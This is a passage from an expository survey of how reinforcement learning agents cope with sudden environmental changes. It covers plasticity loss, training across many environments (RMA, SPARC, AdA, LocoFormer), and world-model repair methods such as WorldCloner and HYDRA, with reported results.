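A sudden change makes this worse because it produces large errors, which cause large updates. Balloch expects the critic to be especially vulnerable, since its old estimates are wrong over whole sequences of states and the errors accumulate. DOPS therefore uses a loss that grows linearly rather than quadratically once the TD error exceeds 1. The 20% of data chosen at random also keeps some old experience in every batch, though too much old experience would bring back the problem of stale data.

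### Networks that stop learning

In loss of plasticity, the network has trouble learning from new data even if those data are correct and plentiful.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues described a related problem in which agents tend to overfit their earliest experience and then fail to learn from later experience. They let a SAC agent collect 100 data points on a task with a four-legged robot and updated its networks 100,000 times on them. The agent then trained normally on almost a million new transitions and still didn't recover.

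In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent with fresh networks quickly approached the best possible performance when given the first agent's stored experience, so bad data were not the cause. The researchers proposed periodically reinitialising some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. In simulated control tasks, these resets raised SAC's average score from 501 to 656 and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. The confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for DrQ. The environment never changed in these tests, so they show that an agent's ability to learn can be impaired before any novelty arrives.

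In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of successive tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of image. Standard networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

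Dohare and colleagues also trained PPO to make a simulated ant walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then did worse after each one. With constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms from earlier research, which don't always occur together:

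- Units die. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If that happens for all data, the training signal through the unit is also zero, so its weights stop changing.
- Weights grow. An update of a given size then changes the network relatively little.
- Features collapse. The units' outputs become so similar that the network has few distinct features left to combine.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces the least-used units with new random ones. In one of their networks, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't immediately change the network's output. In the ant task, PPO with this method and a slight penalty on large weights lost little or no plasticity.

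It is less certain how much loss of plasticity matters after a single sudden change. Dohare and colleagues say it may not occur at all over a few tasks. In Balloch's study, after 10 million steps of training, plain PPO still adapted to the walker's longer legs in 3.4 million steps. But the collapse under constant friction shows that long training alone can cause loss of plasticity.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. Noise could speed up this loss in harder tasks but help to prevent it in easier ones. As a remedy, resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. In the hardest noisy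 settings, unstable value learning was a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

The obstacles may also interact. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia et al., 2026) found that the amount of randomness in a PPO policy significantly affects how much plasticity its network loses. Reducing exploration during training could therefore change both what the agent discovers and how well it can learn from it.

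Researchers don't agree on what causes plasticity loss. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a unified theory and a remedy called Sample Weight Decay. *AltNet* (2025) calls the cause unknown and notes that this makes plasticity hard to measure directly, so researchers measure performance instead. After a novelty, poor performance is weak evidence of plasticity loss, because stale data or too little exploration could also explain it. Nikishin's second experiment is a better test, because if a fresh network learns from the same data and the old one doesn't, the problem is in the old network.

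### When starting from scratch is better

According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to handle a substantial amount of new data is to discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. They compared this with continuing to train the same network, using an image task in which the number of classes grew from 5 to 100. Continued training was better at first, but it began to lose its advantage after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch. Continued training with continual backpropagation did not have this disadvantage.

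All the old images in that test still had correct labels, but a sudden change can make old experience wrong. The agent then has to decide separately whether to keep its weights and whether to keep its data. Nikishin's agents recovered quickly after a reset because they kept their buffers, and they performed much worse when the buffers were emptied. If the keys had been swapped, a fresh network trained on the same buffer would have learned to fetch the yellow key, which would now be the wrong one.

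Störck and colleagues derive that an agent should forget a value completely if the possible error in the old estimate is larger than the error in the baseline that would replace it, and otherwise keep the estimate unchanged. In DoorKey, the yellow key's value of 0.9 is now far from the truth, so a baseline of 0 is better. The value of standing next to the goal is still right, so resetting it would only cause harm. A complete restart is therefore better only when most of what the agent has learned has become wrong, or when its network can no longer learn.

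An agent can recover from a change faster with a partial restart than with a complete one. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) modifies an algorithm that periodically resets every value to the highest possible return, which makes the agent explore everything again. The partial version raises each value only by an amount that reflects how much the environment could have changed. In one test, the agent with the partial restart recovered much faster after an abrupt change at episode 1,001. However, the agent had to know in advance how much the environment could change, and both restarts were timed to coincide with the change, whereas an agent facing a real novelty would know neither the possible size of the change nor its timing.

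Retraining also requires collecting new data. A recommender system gets new data through normal use, and its operators can train a replacement while the old version keeps running. Balloch points out that a robot alone in a changed environment has to collect the data while it is performing badly, which can be dangerous.

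## Can training on many environments prepare an agent for changes nobody listed?

Designers can train an agent on many versions of its environment so that much of its learning happens before any change occurs. They hope that a later change will resemble one of those versions, or that the agent will have learned to learn new ones quickly. The four main methods differ in what the agent can still change after deployment.

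| Method | What changes after deployment | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing | The highest average return of one policy over all training environments |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) | An estimate of hidden physical quantities | The same, for a policy that receives those quantities, then the smallest error in estimating them |
| RL² | The contents of the agent's memory | The highest total return over several episodes in the same environment |
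| Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) | The network's weights | The lowest loss after one or a few updates on a new task |

### One policy for every setting

Domain randomisation trains a single policy in a simulator that draws each environment M at random from a distribution p that the designers choose (written M ~ p). The objective is still J(π), the average return over the training environments.

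In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to vision. They trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. They reasoned that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variation.

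In practice, choosing p takes a good deal of knowledge about the environment where the agent will be deployed. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers first build a simulator close to the real environment and calibrate it, so that the randomised versions cover the real world's variability. They need to know the target environment to do this, so they can't do it for a change that nobody expects.

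In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) add that a policy becomes overly cautious when it has to work everywhere. For example, a robot that can't tell ice from concrete has to walk on concrete as if it might slip.

### Inferring the setting from recent experience

Rapid Motor Adaptation, the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, lets the robot estimate which setting it is in. They used the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg, and trained its controller entirely in simulation, in two phases:

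1. The simulator supplies 17 numbers that the real robot has no access to, including friction, the mass and position of its load, and the strength of its 12 motors. An encoder network condenses them into eight numbers, z. The base policy receives z, the state of the robot and the previous action, and outputs a target position for each joint. PPO trains the encoder and the policy together for 1.2 billion steps, which takes about a day on an ordinary desktop computer.
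2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions. Training minimises ‖ẑ − z‖², the squared difference between its estimate ẑ and the true z. Meanwhile the base policy acts on the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking.

The module can estimate z because the same motor command produces a different movement on a slippery floor or under a heavy load. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate ten times a second without changing any network weights.

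The table shows success rates in simulation, where the conditions changed about once a second.

| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Receives the true z | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimates the raw physical quantities instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA without the adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Searches for the best z using 40,000 samples of walking | 41.7% |

The last method is far too slow for conditions that change so often. RMA performs nearly as well as the policy that receives the true z, but the test conditions extended only slightly beyond the training range. For example, the heaviest load was 7 kg in the test and 6 kg in training.

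The real robot faced larger departures from its training environments, none of which contained stairs, vegetation or ground that gives way. It still crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts and crossed an oily sheet with plastic on its feet in 90%. It also carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest training load. Many of these figures come from only a few attempts, with five per condition in the indoor tests.

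The robot was not trained on mud or grass, but these resist or destabilise its legs, as the uneven ground, heavy loads and weak motors in training did. That is probably why the same eight numbers were still useful. Kumar and colleagues advise that training should cover the situations the robot will encounter.

### Outside the training range

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2025) tested SPARC, a successor to RMA, on cars it had never driven. SPARC trains the base policy and the adaptation module at the same time instead of in two phases. The researchers sorted about 500 cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7 by how unusual their mass, dimensions, drive train and other features were. They trained on the most typical 80% and tested on the rest. The table shows the percentage of cars with which each policy completed a lap.

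| Policy | Grand Valley, typical cars | Grand Valley, unusual cars | Nürburgring, typical cars | Nürburgring, unusual cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the current situation | 100 | 95 | 96 | 82 |
| Also sees recent history | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| RMA | 100 | 97 | 88 | 78 |
| SPARC | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |
| Receives the car's true features | 100 | 91 | 99 | 90 |

The policy in the first row uses only domain randomisation, and it still finished with 95% of the unusual cars on Grand Valley. Estimating the car's properties helped only SPARC, which gained three percentage points there and seven on the much longer Nürburgring. RMA did worse than plain domain randomisation on the Nürburgring, even with typical cars. Grooten and colleagues blame the step between RMA's two phases, when someone has to choose one version of the base policy to keep.

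The last row is the most informative about novelty because it shows that an agent can have exact information about a change and still act badly. The policy was told exactly which car it was driving, yet it finished with the fewest unusual cars on Grand Valley. On a third track it finished with 85% of them, while every other policy managed at least 99%. It lacked the recent history that SPARC uses, but so did the policy in the first row, which did better on both tracks. More likely, it had never learned how to respond to the unusual cars' extreme values.

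When the researchers varied only the engine power and mass of one car, training on 75% to 125% of the normal values and testing on 50% to 150%, every policy completed a lap in at least 98% of the settings outside the training range. RMA struggled mainly at the combined extreme of low mass and high engine power.

An update to the game changed its physics in ways the researchers didn't know exactly, which created an unplanned test. SPARC slowed only slightly after the update, while the other policies slowed much more. Fewer than 5% of the unusual cars failed to finish when SPARC drove them, compared with about 10% for the policy that received the car's features. This is the closest any test of SPARC comes to a change nobody listed, although an update to a realistic racing game presumably alters its physics only moderately.

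### Practising how to learn

RMA can infer only what helps to predict quantities that its designers put into the simulator. The method in *RL²* (2016) leaves the choice of what to remember to training. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, plays K episodes in one environment and keeps its memory between them. It then starts again in another environment with an empty memory. The objective is

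J = average over M ~ p of the total return over K episodes in M

*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes slow learning, in which the weights change only once every K episodes, and fast learning, in which the memory changes as the agent acts. The weights can stay fixed after deployment.

This objective makes exploration worthwhile when the agent has enough time to use what it finds. Suppose a known route in DoorKey earns 0.8, and an untested shortcut earns 0.95 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing. Trying the shortcut earns 0.285 on average, so an agent with one episode left should take the known route. An agent with more time can try the shortcut once and then use whichever route is better, which earns an average of 0.845 per episode from then on. With 13 or more episodes, trying the shortcut first gives a higher expected total than always taking the known route.

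But the rules in this kind of training stay fixed until the memory is cleared. If the yellow key has opened the door in ten episodes, nothing in training has prepared the agent for the key to stop working in the eleventh. Designers who want an agent to cope with sudden changes have to include some in its training. Kumar and colleagues did so by changing the simulated conditions about once every 250 steps.

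Researchers now often call this approach in-context reinforcement learning, particularly when the memory is the context of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. In the problem described in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), the agent may never have seen the new task, but the task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks.

MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), changes the weights instead. It looks for initial weights θ from which ordinary gradient descent makes rapid progress on any training task. In the notation of *Deep Compressed Sensing* (2019), with L for the loss on task T and α for the step size, the agent adapts by

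θ′ = θ − α∇L(T; θ)

and training chooses θ to minimise the average of L(T; θ′), the loss after the update.

Suppose a network has one weight, θ, and the loss on each task is (θ − c)², where c is the ideal weight for that task. If the training tasks have c = 1 and c = −1, MAML starts from θ = 0. With a step size of α = 0.4, one update reduces the loss on either task from 1 to 0.04. On a new task with c = 10, one update leaves a loss of 4, which is 100 times as much. Further updates will eventually bring the loss down, so MAML sets no fixed limit on what the agent can learn. But the agent no longer has a good starting point, and each update requires more experience in the changed environment. Kumar and colleagues object that even a few attempts may be too many for a robot that can damage itself by falling.

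### The Adaptive Agent

The largest early test of the RL² approach came from DeepMind. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained the Adaptive Agent (AdA) in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules differ from task to task. When a yellow sphere and a black cube come near each other, for example, a rule might replace them with a purple cube. The agent has a first-person view, often doesn't know the rules, and may trigger one that makes the goal unreachable. XLand can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and AdA trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion.

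Each task consisted of one to six trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset between trials, but AdA kept its memory, which covered 1,800 observations, enough for six trials of the maximum length. The memory was a transformer, which can attend to individual past moments. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in this world, but it achieved most of the transformer's performance once the researchers added an attention mechanism.

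Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so a program selects the training tasks. It looks for tasks with high regret, which here means the best possible return minus the agent's return. Regret is zero for a task the agent has mastered and for an impossible one. The best possible return is unknown, so the program estimates regret from signals such as errors in the agent's predictions. It bases this estimate on only the last trial, which favours tasks that the agent still does badly on after a chance to adapt. Selecting tasks this way gave much better results than drawing them at random, although the comparison used a single training run for each method.

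AdA did better with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. In one hand-written task, it had to hold a black cube that didn't exist at first. One hidden rule created the cube, and another destroyed the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different combinations in the early trials, then repeated the successful one more efficiently.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human players' did. The players complained of lag, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast each improved than of who played better. AdA had also already trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to at least a century of play.

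The exceptions show how much AdA depended on its training tasks. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations helped AdA with some tasks but could not make up for such gaps in its training.

AdA's ability to keep learning had a similar limit. After training with at most six trials per task, it stopped improving beyond 13 trials. When the researchers raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened its memory, it continued to improve for over half an hour. The rules didn't change partway through a task in either case, so the experiments show that AdA can learn unfamiliar rules quickly but don't test whether it would give up a rule that had stopped working.

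### Programs that design the training

AdA's program selects tasks from a fixed pool, whereas PAIRED, an earlier method that Bauer and colleagues describe, trains a second agent to construct tasks for the first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends selection by regret to two-player games. A level may be easy against one opponent but hard against another, so the method, MAESTRO, keeps a separate store of high-regret levels for each opponent. As training progressed, its laser-tag arenas had more walls and its racing tracks had more sharp turns.

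Designers who use these programs don't have to choose each environment, but they still have to define what an environment can contain. Samvelyan's MiniHack has a small language for describing levels of the dungeon game NetHack, with commands for terrain, rivers of lava and monsters. A generator that uses such a language can produce endless levels, but only from the elements the language provides. Boult and colleagues objected to lists of novelty types for the same reason.

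### One controller for 100,000 robots

In *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), the training environments differ mainly in the agent's own body. A program generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and varied their joints, masses and motors. One transformer learned to control them all under an objective like RL²'s. Its memory persists after a fall.

In simulation, Liu and colleagues tested their controller on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 at first and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for controllers trained on each robot. A recurrent network with the same training scored 0.37. When the researchers doubled the range of random variation, the robots stayed upright longer the more time they had to adapt.

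The tests on real robots came closer to sudden novelty:

- The researchers locked a knee while a four-legged robot was walking. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back, and was walking on three legs within two to three seconds.
- They locked the wheels of a rolling robot, which switched to walking. It went back to rolling when they unlocked them.
- They cut off a robot's lower legs. It stepped in place at first, then learned to move forward by swinging its thighs. The paper gives the time as seven to eight seconds in one place and tens of seconds in another.
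- They ran a robot on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on the first attempt but walked stably on the third.

Training included no three-legged robots or amputated legs, but it varied joint limits, motor control and limb dimensions widely, and a locked knee is similar to a joint with hardly any range. Liu and colleagues give no success rates for the real robots, so it is unclear how often such recoveries happen.

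### Searching a map of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, prepared a six-legged robot for damage without simulating any damage. Their method prepares a variety of behaviours instead of a variety of environments:

1. Before deployment, an algorithm tries millions of gaits on a simulation of the intact robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, and keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination. Of the 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, about 13,000 end up with a gait.
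2. When the real robot notices a drop in its performance, it picks a promising gait from this map, tries it and measures its speed.
3. It updates the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones, using a statistical model called a Gaussian process. If a gait that relies on a broken leg does badly, the predictions for similar gaits fall too.
4. It repeats this until a gait it has tested reaches at least 90% of the best speed it predicts for any gait on the map.

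The table compares the median speed after this search with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg at half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

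The search took a median of eight trials and 66 seconds in the four damaged conditions. A robot arm with eight joints recovered from 14 kinds of damage in under two minutes, usually in fewer than ten trials. Without the map, a standard search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found no working gait.

The method needs only one gait on the map that still works, so nobody had to list the kinds of damage. With a leg missing, many of the gaits that still worked were those that had hardly used that leg. The method's success did not seem to depend on Cully and colleagues' choice to sort gaits by leg use, since the results were similar when they sorted them by six properties chosen at random from 63.

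The map still limits what the robot can do. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) argues that the map fits only one robot design and may not cover every situation. In DoorKey, the equivalent of the map would be a collection of varied routes, including some that use the blue key.

### How far a broad training set reaches

All these methods except Cully's map learn a prior over changes, and that prior favours responses to the kinds of change that were common in training. They have the same gap as the epistemic POMDP argument, where the agent hedges only between worlds it considers possible.

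If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy's average return under a new distribution of environments q differs from its average under the training distribution p by at most d(p, q), the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of environments. If nine in ten new environments come from p and the tenth from elsewhere, the average can fall by at most 0.1. But if q consists of a single change that p gives no probability, then d = 1 and the bound guarantees nothing about the return. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives more detailed bounds for cases where the training and test tasks come from different distributions.

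An agent may still succeed without a guarantee, and defenders of broad training can argue, as Tobin and colleagues did, that a wide enough range of training environments leaves little outside it. AdA's results partly support this. Training on 25 billion tasks instead of 200 million raised its scores on new tasks, especially the ones that were hardest for it, and the larger model benefited more. But those new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

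The reply is most convincing for physical changes. Friction, weight and motor strength vary continuously, and many different causes affect a robot through the same few forces. A policy that has learned how to respond over part of the range can often extrapolate beyond it, as the racing car's policy did at 150% of normal power. When a rule changes, an agent has less to extrapolate from. There is no setting halfway between a door that opens with a yellow key and one that opens with a blue key, so an agent that has only needed yellow keys has no trend to follow.

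The number of tasks is also a poor measure of breadth. XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks combine four shapes, three colours and a few relations, such as one object being near or touching another. Even the hand-written test tasks used these elements, and AdA still failed the one that needed a tool.

A broader training set also has drawbacks. LocoFormer took 500 times as much computing power to train as a controller for one robot, although that is far less per robot. More possibilities can also mean a longer search. If only one key opens a door and all are equally likely, an agent that tries them in turn fails 0.5 times on average with two keys and 9.5 times with 20. A prior that treated every possibility as equally likely would not help the agent decide what to try first.

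A better test of the reply is to leave whole kinds of task out of training, as *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does. It trains a language model to learn from repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, then tests it on others, such as Mastermind and mazes, where the strategies it learned are of little direct use. Even this separation is incomplete, because the model's pretraining data probably included text about Mastermind and mazes.

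## Does an explicit world model let an agent repair only what changed?

Most of what an agent has learned about DoorKey remains true after the keys swap. A policy network doesn't store what it has learned as separate facts, so training it on a new one can disturb the others. An explicit world model stores them as separate statements about what each action does and when. An agent with such a model can respond to a change in four steps:

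1. It predicts the outcome of each action.
2. It treats a prediction that keeps failing as evidence that the environment has changed.
3. It makes the smallest revision to the model that explains what happened.
4. It plans with the revised model, or uses it to generate practice for its policy.

Repairing only the changed rule could save a lot of time. In the Q-learning example with γ = 0.99, the agent needed 1,099 failures before it stopped preferring the yellow key, whereas a single failed toggle contradicts an explicit rule that the yellow key always opens the door. But the failure shows only that the old rule is wrong, so the agent still has to discover that the blue key works.

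### Rules that one observation can change

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduces WorldCloner, an agent that combines a PPO policy with a list of learned rules. Each rule consists of a condition on the state, an action, and an effect, which is the difference between the next state and the current one. For example, if the agent is at (3, 5) facing east with the yellow key, and the door is locked, unlocking changes the door from "locked" to "closed". Conditions specify intervals for numeric variables and sets of values for categorical ones.

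After each step, the agent compares what happened with its rules:

- If a rule predicted the effect correctly, nothing changes.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions don't cover the state, the agent widens them. Suppose a rule says that moving forward works at positions from (1, 1) to (5, 2). If the agent then moves forward successfully at (3, 4), the range grows to (5, 4).
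- If no rule fits, the agent creates one that covers only the exact state it was in.
- If a rule covers the state but predicts the wrong effect, the agent splits the rule's conditions and adds a new rule for what it saw.

In an empty grid, the rules' predictions were almost perfect after about 2,000 steps. Balloch and colleagues were not surprised, since grid worlds are simple and deterministic.

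The agent stops learning once the rules and the policy have settled. It resumes when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when its predictions fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same state. After the keys swap, the rule for the yellow key fails. This rule covers only one situation, so splitting it leaves nothing and the agent deletes it. The agent then adds a rule that unlocking with the yellow key has no effect, and keeps the rules about walls and movement as they were.

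The policy then trains on 60% real experience and 40% experience simulated with the revised rules. In simulation, the agent can repeatedly arrive at the door with the yellow key and earn nothing, so the value it assigns to going there falls after fewer real failures. The agent begins to act more randomly and eventually tries the blue key. From this it learns another rule, and simulated practice helps the policy learn to use it.

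### Fast repairs, slow recovery

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent with an entirely neural world model. The table shows how many steps each agent needed to recover in the changed environment, averaged over three runs.

| Change | WorldCloner | DreamerV2 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other key opens the door | 980,000 | 530,000 | 2,250,000 |
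| Safe lava becomes deadly | 1,070,000 | 1,050,000 | 2,080,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes safe | 83,000 | Never adapted | 139,000 |

WorldCloner recovered faster than PPO after all three changes, but its explicit rules gave it no speed advantage over Dreamer in two of them. Dreamer needed about half as many steps as WorldCloner after the key swap and about the same number when the lava became deadly. The rules did save computation, since WorldCloner made 1.6 million policy updates after the key swap, compared with 382 million for Dreamer, which trains its policy only on simulated experience.

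When the lava became safe, Dreamer never found the shortcut, even after 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy it trained in simulation avoided lava and collected no experience that could correct the model. WorldCloner and PPO escaped this loop because their policies varied slightly, though both took more than 25,000 steps to react. An explicit rule has the same weakness, because the agent can't discover that "lava is deadly" is false until it steps on lava.

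The figures also suggest that WorldCloner spent most of its recovery time retraining its policy and looking for something that worked, since it can correct a rule after a single observation. Its count of policy updates equals its real steps divided by 0.6, so the count appears to include simulated steps. By that measure, WorldCloner needed 138,000 steps to exploit the safe lava and PPO needed 139,000, which means simulated steps replaced real ones almost one for one. After the key swap, WorldCloner's total was 28% lower than PPO's. More simulation might have saved more real steps, but the agent did not regain its full performance with a higher share of simulated experience.

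With only three runs per result, the ranking of WorldCloner and Dreamer is uncertain. Both agents' results varied widely after the key swap and when the lava became deadly. In some runs they found the new solution very early but failed to converge on it. Plain PPO needed 2.25 million steps to recover from the key swap in this experiment but 1.50 million in Balloch's later comparison of exploration methods. That difference is larger than the one between WorldCloner and Dreamer. NoisyNets, which has no world model, recovered in 0.97 million steps in the later comparison. The settings may differ, but there is not yet clear evidence that a rule model has an advantage over a policy that explores more.

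### Concepts inside a neural model

WorldCloner gets the colour and position of every object from MiniGrid, but a robot with a camera has no such list. Balloch's Concept Bottleneck World Models address this by adding a layer to a neural world model. Each number in the layer predicts whether one named concept is true, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On 90 tasks from the robot benchmark LIBERO, the layer's predictions were correct 91.9% of the time on average.

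Balloch concludes that embedding concepts helps a model preserve knowledge and adapt. But the accuracy figure may be less impressive than it looks, because if a concept is true in only 10% of scenes, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time. If ten concepts describe a scene and the errors are independent, a model with that accuracy gets all ten right only 43% of the time. An agent that treated every wrong concept as a sign of change would therefore raise frequent false alarms.

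The layer also makes only part of the model explicit. An engineer could see that the model predicted the door would open, but the knowledge that produced this prediction is still spread across the network's weights, so the agent can't delete it the way WorldCloner deletes a rule.

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, use symbols for the narrower purpose of adapting to changed rewards. Their model predicts rewards from only the symbolic part of its internal state, so it can switch to a new reward function without further experience if the same symbols can express it. This helps when, for example, a goal moves to another square. Swapped keys change what actions do, so the agent would still have to learn new transitions.

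### Searching for a repair

HYDRA, the planning agent that Chao and colleagues adapted to a simulated air strike, starts with a model that engineers write by hand in PDDL+. This planning language describes actions, events and continuous processes separately. In Angry Birds, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event, so the agent can revise its model of one without changing the other.

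Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, explain how HYDRA decides that its model is wrong. It simulates its plan, compares the predicted states with those it observed, and calculates an inconsistency score:

C = (1/n) × Σ γⁱ × (distance between observed state i and predicted state i)

Here n is the length of the observed sequence. The discount γ is below 1, so later states count for less. Without it, small sensor and rounding errors would build up over time and dominate the score.

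Engineers set the threshold for C by hand, based on how accurate they think the model is. In CartPole++, where the cart can move in four directions, the model is accurate and the threshold is 0.009. The Angry Birds model is much rougher, so it uses a different score, which is the error in the bird's maximum height plus 50 points for each pig whose survival the model mispredicted. HYDRA declares a novelty only after this score exceeds a threshold of 10 in more than three consecutive episodes. In the Minecraft task of crafting a pogo stick, the score mainly counts unexpected differences in the number of objects, and the threshold is 2.

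HYDRA also checks for objects it doesn't recognise. It shoots a bird at an unfamiliar object in Angry Birds and picks one up in Minecraft. In Angry Birds, a neural network predicts the reward for each shot, and HYDRA treats a persistent difference between the predicted and actual rewards as evidence of change.

HYDRA repairs its model by searching through combinations of small changes, such as adding a fixed amount to gravity. It applies each combination to the model, simulates the old plan again, and recalculates C. The search ends when C falls below the threshold.

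Suppose the model sets gravity at 10 m/s², the true value has risen to 14, and each repair step adds or subtracts 2. The model predicts that a dropped object falls 5 metres in the first second, but the object actually falls 7. Adding 2 to gravity reduces the error from 2 metres to 1, and adding 2 again removes it. HYDRA tests each repair against an episode it has already recorded, so it needs no new attempts in the real environment to do this.

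However, the search grows quickly. If ten quantities can each go up or down, there are 20 possible first steps, 400 sequences of two steps and 8,000 of three. Engineers therefore mark some quantities as repairable and leave the rest fixed. Mohan and colleagues also assume at most one novelty per trial. They justify this by analogy with diagnosing machines, where two independent faults at once are much rarer than one.

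HYDRA can choose the wrong explanation and still act correctly. Without air resistance, a bird launched at speed v and angle θ has height

y = x tan θ − gx² ÷ (2v² cos² θ)

at horizontal distance x. Gravity and speed affect the path only through g/v², so doubling gravity has the same effect as cutting the launch speed by 29%. A planner with either repair would aim equally well. The two repairs differ in how fast the bird hits the target, so the wrong one could still mislead the agent about damage.

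Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts quickly and with few interactions to certain types of novelty in these tasks. The restriction to certain types fits Chao's air-strike results, which varied widely with the kind of change.

### When the model lacks an action

Changing a number in the agent's model is not enough when the agent needs an action the model doesn't contain. If a robot has only picked up a coffee pod from a table and the pod is now in a closed drawer, no adjustment to its existing actions will produce a plan.

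Goel and colleagues, who built NovelGridworlds, addressed this problem in RAPid-Learn (2022) and a broader cognitive architecture (2024). *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (Lu, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as starting a reinforcement learning agent when the planner finds no plan. The agent explores until it reaches a state from which the planner can reach the goal. In DoorKey, the agent would only have to learn how to open the door, and the planner could handle the walk to the goal.

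This approach confines learning to the missing part, but the agent still has to find a useful state by exploring. A robot that moves at random will almost never open a drawer and take something out. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) tries to improve exploration by rewarding the agent for reaching situations that its neural model predicts badly, while a symbolic model plans at a higher level. The combination learned faster than earlier hybrids in a robot task where several novelties occurred in sequence.

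Lu and colleagues instead ask a language model what is missing. Their planner describes each action by its preconditions and effects. When it can't find a plan, the method works as follows:

1. The language model (OpenAI's o3) receives the current state, the goal and the existing actions, and proposes at most one new action. It does this five times, and the most common answer wins.
2. The planner checks whether the goal is now reachable. If it isn't, the method moves to the states it can reach and asks again.
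3. A second model, o4-mini, writes three candidate reward functions for learning the new action. For opening a drawer, a function might measure how far the handle has moved away from the cabinet.
4. A separate PPO agent trains with each function, and the method periodically drops the worst one. The agents learn one effect at a time, so they must grasp the handle before they can earn anything for opening the drawer.

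Repeating the question helps if the mistakes vary. If each answer were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, at least three of five answers would be right 84% of the time.

The experiments used simulated robot arms. The baseline was a PPO agent that explored for up to a million steps. Each method had ten runs per task.

| What is new | Language model and planner: successes | Time | Exploration: successes | Time |
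|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lid covers a pot | 10 | 75 seconds | 10 | 86 seconds |
| A nut sits on a round peg | 10 | 121 seconds | 0 | Over 7 hours |
| A coffee pod is in a box | 10 | 45 seconds | 0 | Over 7 hours |
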